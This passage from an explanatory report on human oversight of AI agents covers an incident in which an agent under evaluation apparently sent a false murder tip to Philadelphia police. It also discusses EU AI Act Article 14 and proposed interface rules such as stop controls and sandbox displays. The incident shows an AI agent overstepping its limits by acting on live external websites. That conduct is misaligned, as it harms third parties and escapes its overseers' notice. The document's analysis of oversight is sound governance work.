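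Anthropic found the incidents in a later review, disclosed them and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which should prevent similar ones. But by then the police had held a false tip for two months without knowing where it came from. If a detective had believed it, an innocent person might have been questioned about a murder, and a correction in September could not have undone that. Anthropic called the impact of the incidents minimal, but for this tip that was due more to the spam label than to Anthropic's oversight.

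Anthropic lacked knowledge, one of the four conditions. It had the power to cut its evaluations off from the internet, as it later did, but it couldn't respond to an action it hadn't noticed. A limit set beforehand would have suited this case far better. Evaluators can test an agent on a copy of a police website, or block it from submitting forms to sites outside an approved list, provided the agent can't work around the block.

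The two months also include both the time taken to detect the tip and the time taken to report it. Slow detection calls for better monitoring, while slow reporting calls for a rule about how soon to tell the people affected, so companies that disclose such incidents should give the two periods separately.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include those that screen job applicants but not a family's museum agent. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and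 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety laws.

Article 14 lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
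- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Sterz and colleagues compared the 2024 text with their own conditions. The last two abilities give the overseer causal power and depend on her self-control, and understanding the system and its output gives her epistemic access. The text has no direct equivalent of fitting intentions, though the Act's penalties give companies a reason to comply. They criticise the list as uneven because it includes something as specific as a stop button and something as vague as "understanding". It also names only one of many psychological biases and leaves out the system's input, which an overseer may also need to understand. Courts will have to decide what counts as effective oversight.

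The list is harder to apply to agents. An employer can reverse a ranking of job applicants before anyone acts on it, but if an agent has already sent the rejections, reversing its output means writing to people who may have accepted other jobs. It is also harder to halt an agent in a safe state when it is halfway through a payment or a batch of emails. Baum and colleagues think that limits set beforehand can count as oversight under Article 14. That reading seems sensible, because otherwise a company could comply only by having someone watch the agent, which is the form of oversight that people find hardest to keep up. But the company should have to show that the limits hold, so that it can't satisfy the law just by writing them down.

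### Regulating the interface

In December 2025, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, proposed a more concrete approach, which is to regulate what agents show their users and what controls they offer. Feng also helped devise the five user roles. The researchers examined 22 agent systems and identified six features that a law could require:

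- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions;
- controls for interrupting the agent and taking over;
- a "watch mode" for sensitive websites, in which the user has to supervise and the agent collects less information;
- rules that the user can set;
- a memory that the user can inspect and correct;
- for agents with deep access to a computer, a display showing that they are working in a sealed environment and whether it is still secure.

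Lawmakers already regulate interfaces in other areas. Marketing emails in several countries must include an easy way to unsubscribe, and accessibility laws require websites to work for people with disabilities. An interface rule can also force changes to the agent itself, because a developer can't offer a working stop button without building an agent that can be stopped. Many agents already have some of these features because users like them. Feng and colleagues want the law to prevent developers from removing them for convenience or because a test suggested that users didn't mind.

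The dispute over Claude Code's file names shows the appeal and the main weakness of this idea. A rule requiring visible actions might have discouraged Anthropic from hiding the names, but "Read 3 files" is arguably a visible action too. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that too little detail undermines oversight and too much overwhelms people, so a law would have to specify how much detail to show in products that change every few weeks. They also acknowledge that the reasoning on display may not reflect how the model reached its decision, that people in watch mode may not be paying attention, and that a poor measure of security could reassure users whose sealed environment has a leak.

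Feng and colleagues cite privacy law as a precedent for regulating interfaces, although it also led to cookie banners. They recommend learning from that history, testing the effects on users, and training evaluators to verify that each feature behaves as expected. An evaluator learns very little by confirming that a trace exists, because people in several experiments accepted wrong answers even with a trace in front of them. Evaluators should apply a more demanding standard, such as requiring that users can halt the agent from their phones within a few seconds, or that typical users catch a stated share of planted mistakes.

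Feng and colleagues would start with the features that developers have the least commercial reason to provide, such as the security display, to avoid spending effort on what the market already supplies. However, there is no agreed way to measure whether a sealed environment is secure. An interface also protects only the people who can see it. None of the six features would have helped the Philadelphia police, who needed a quick message from Anthropic, or at least some sign that the tip came from an agent.
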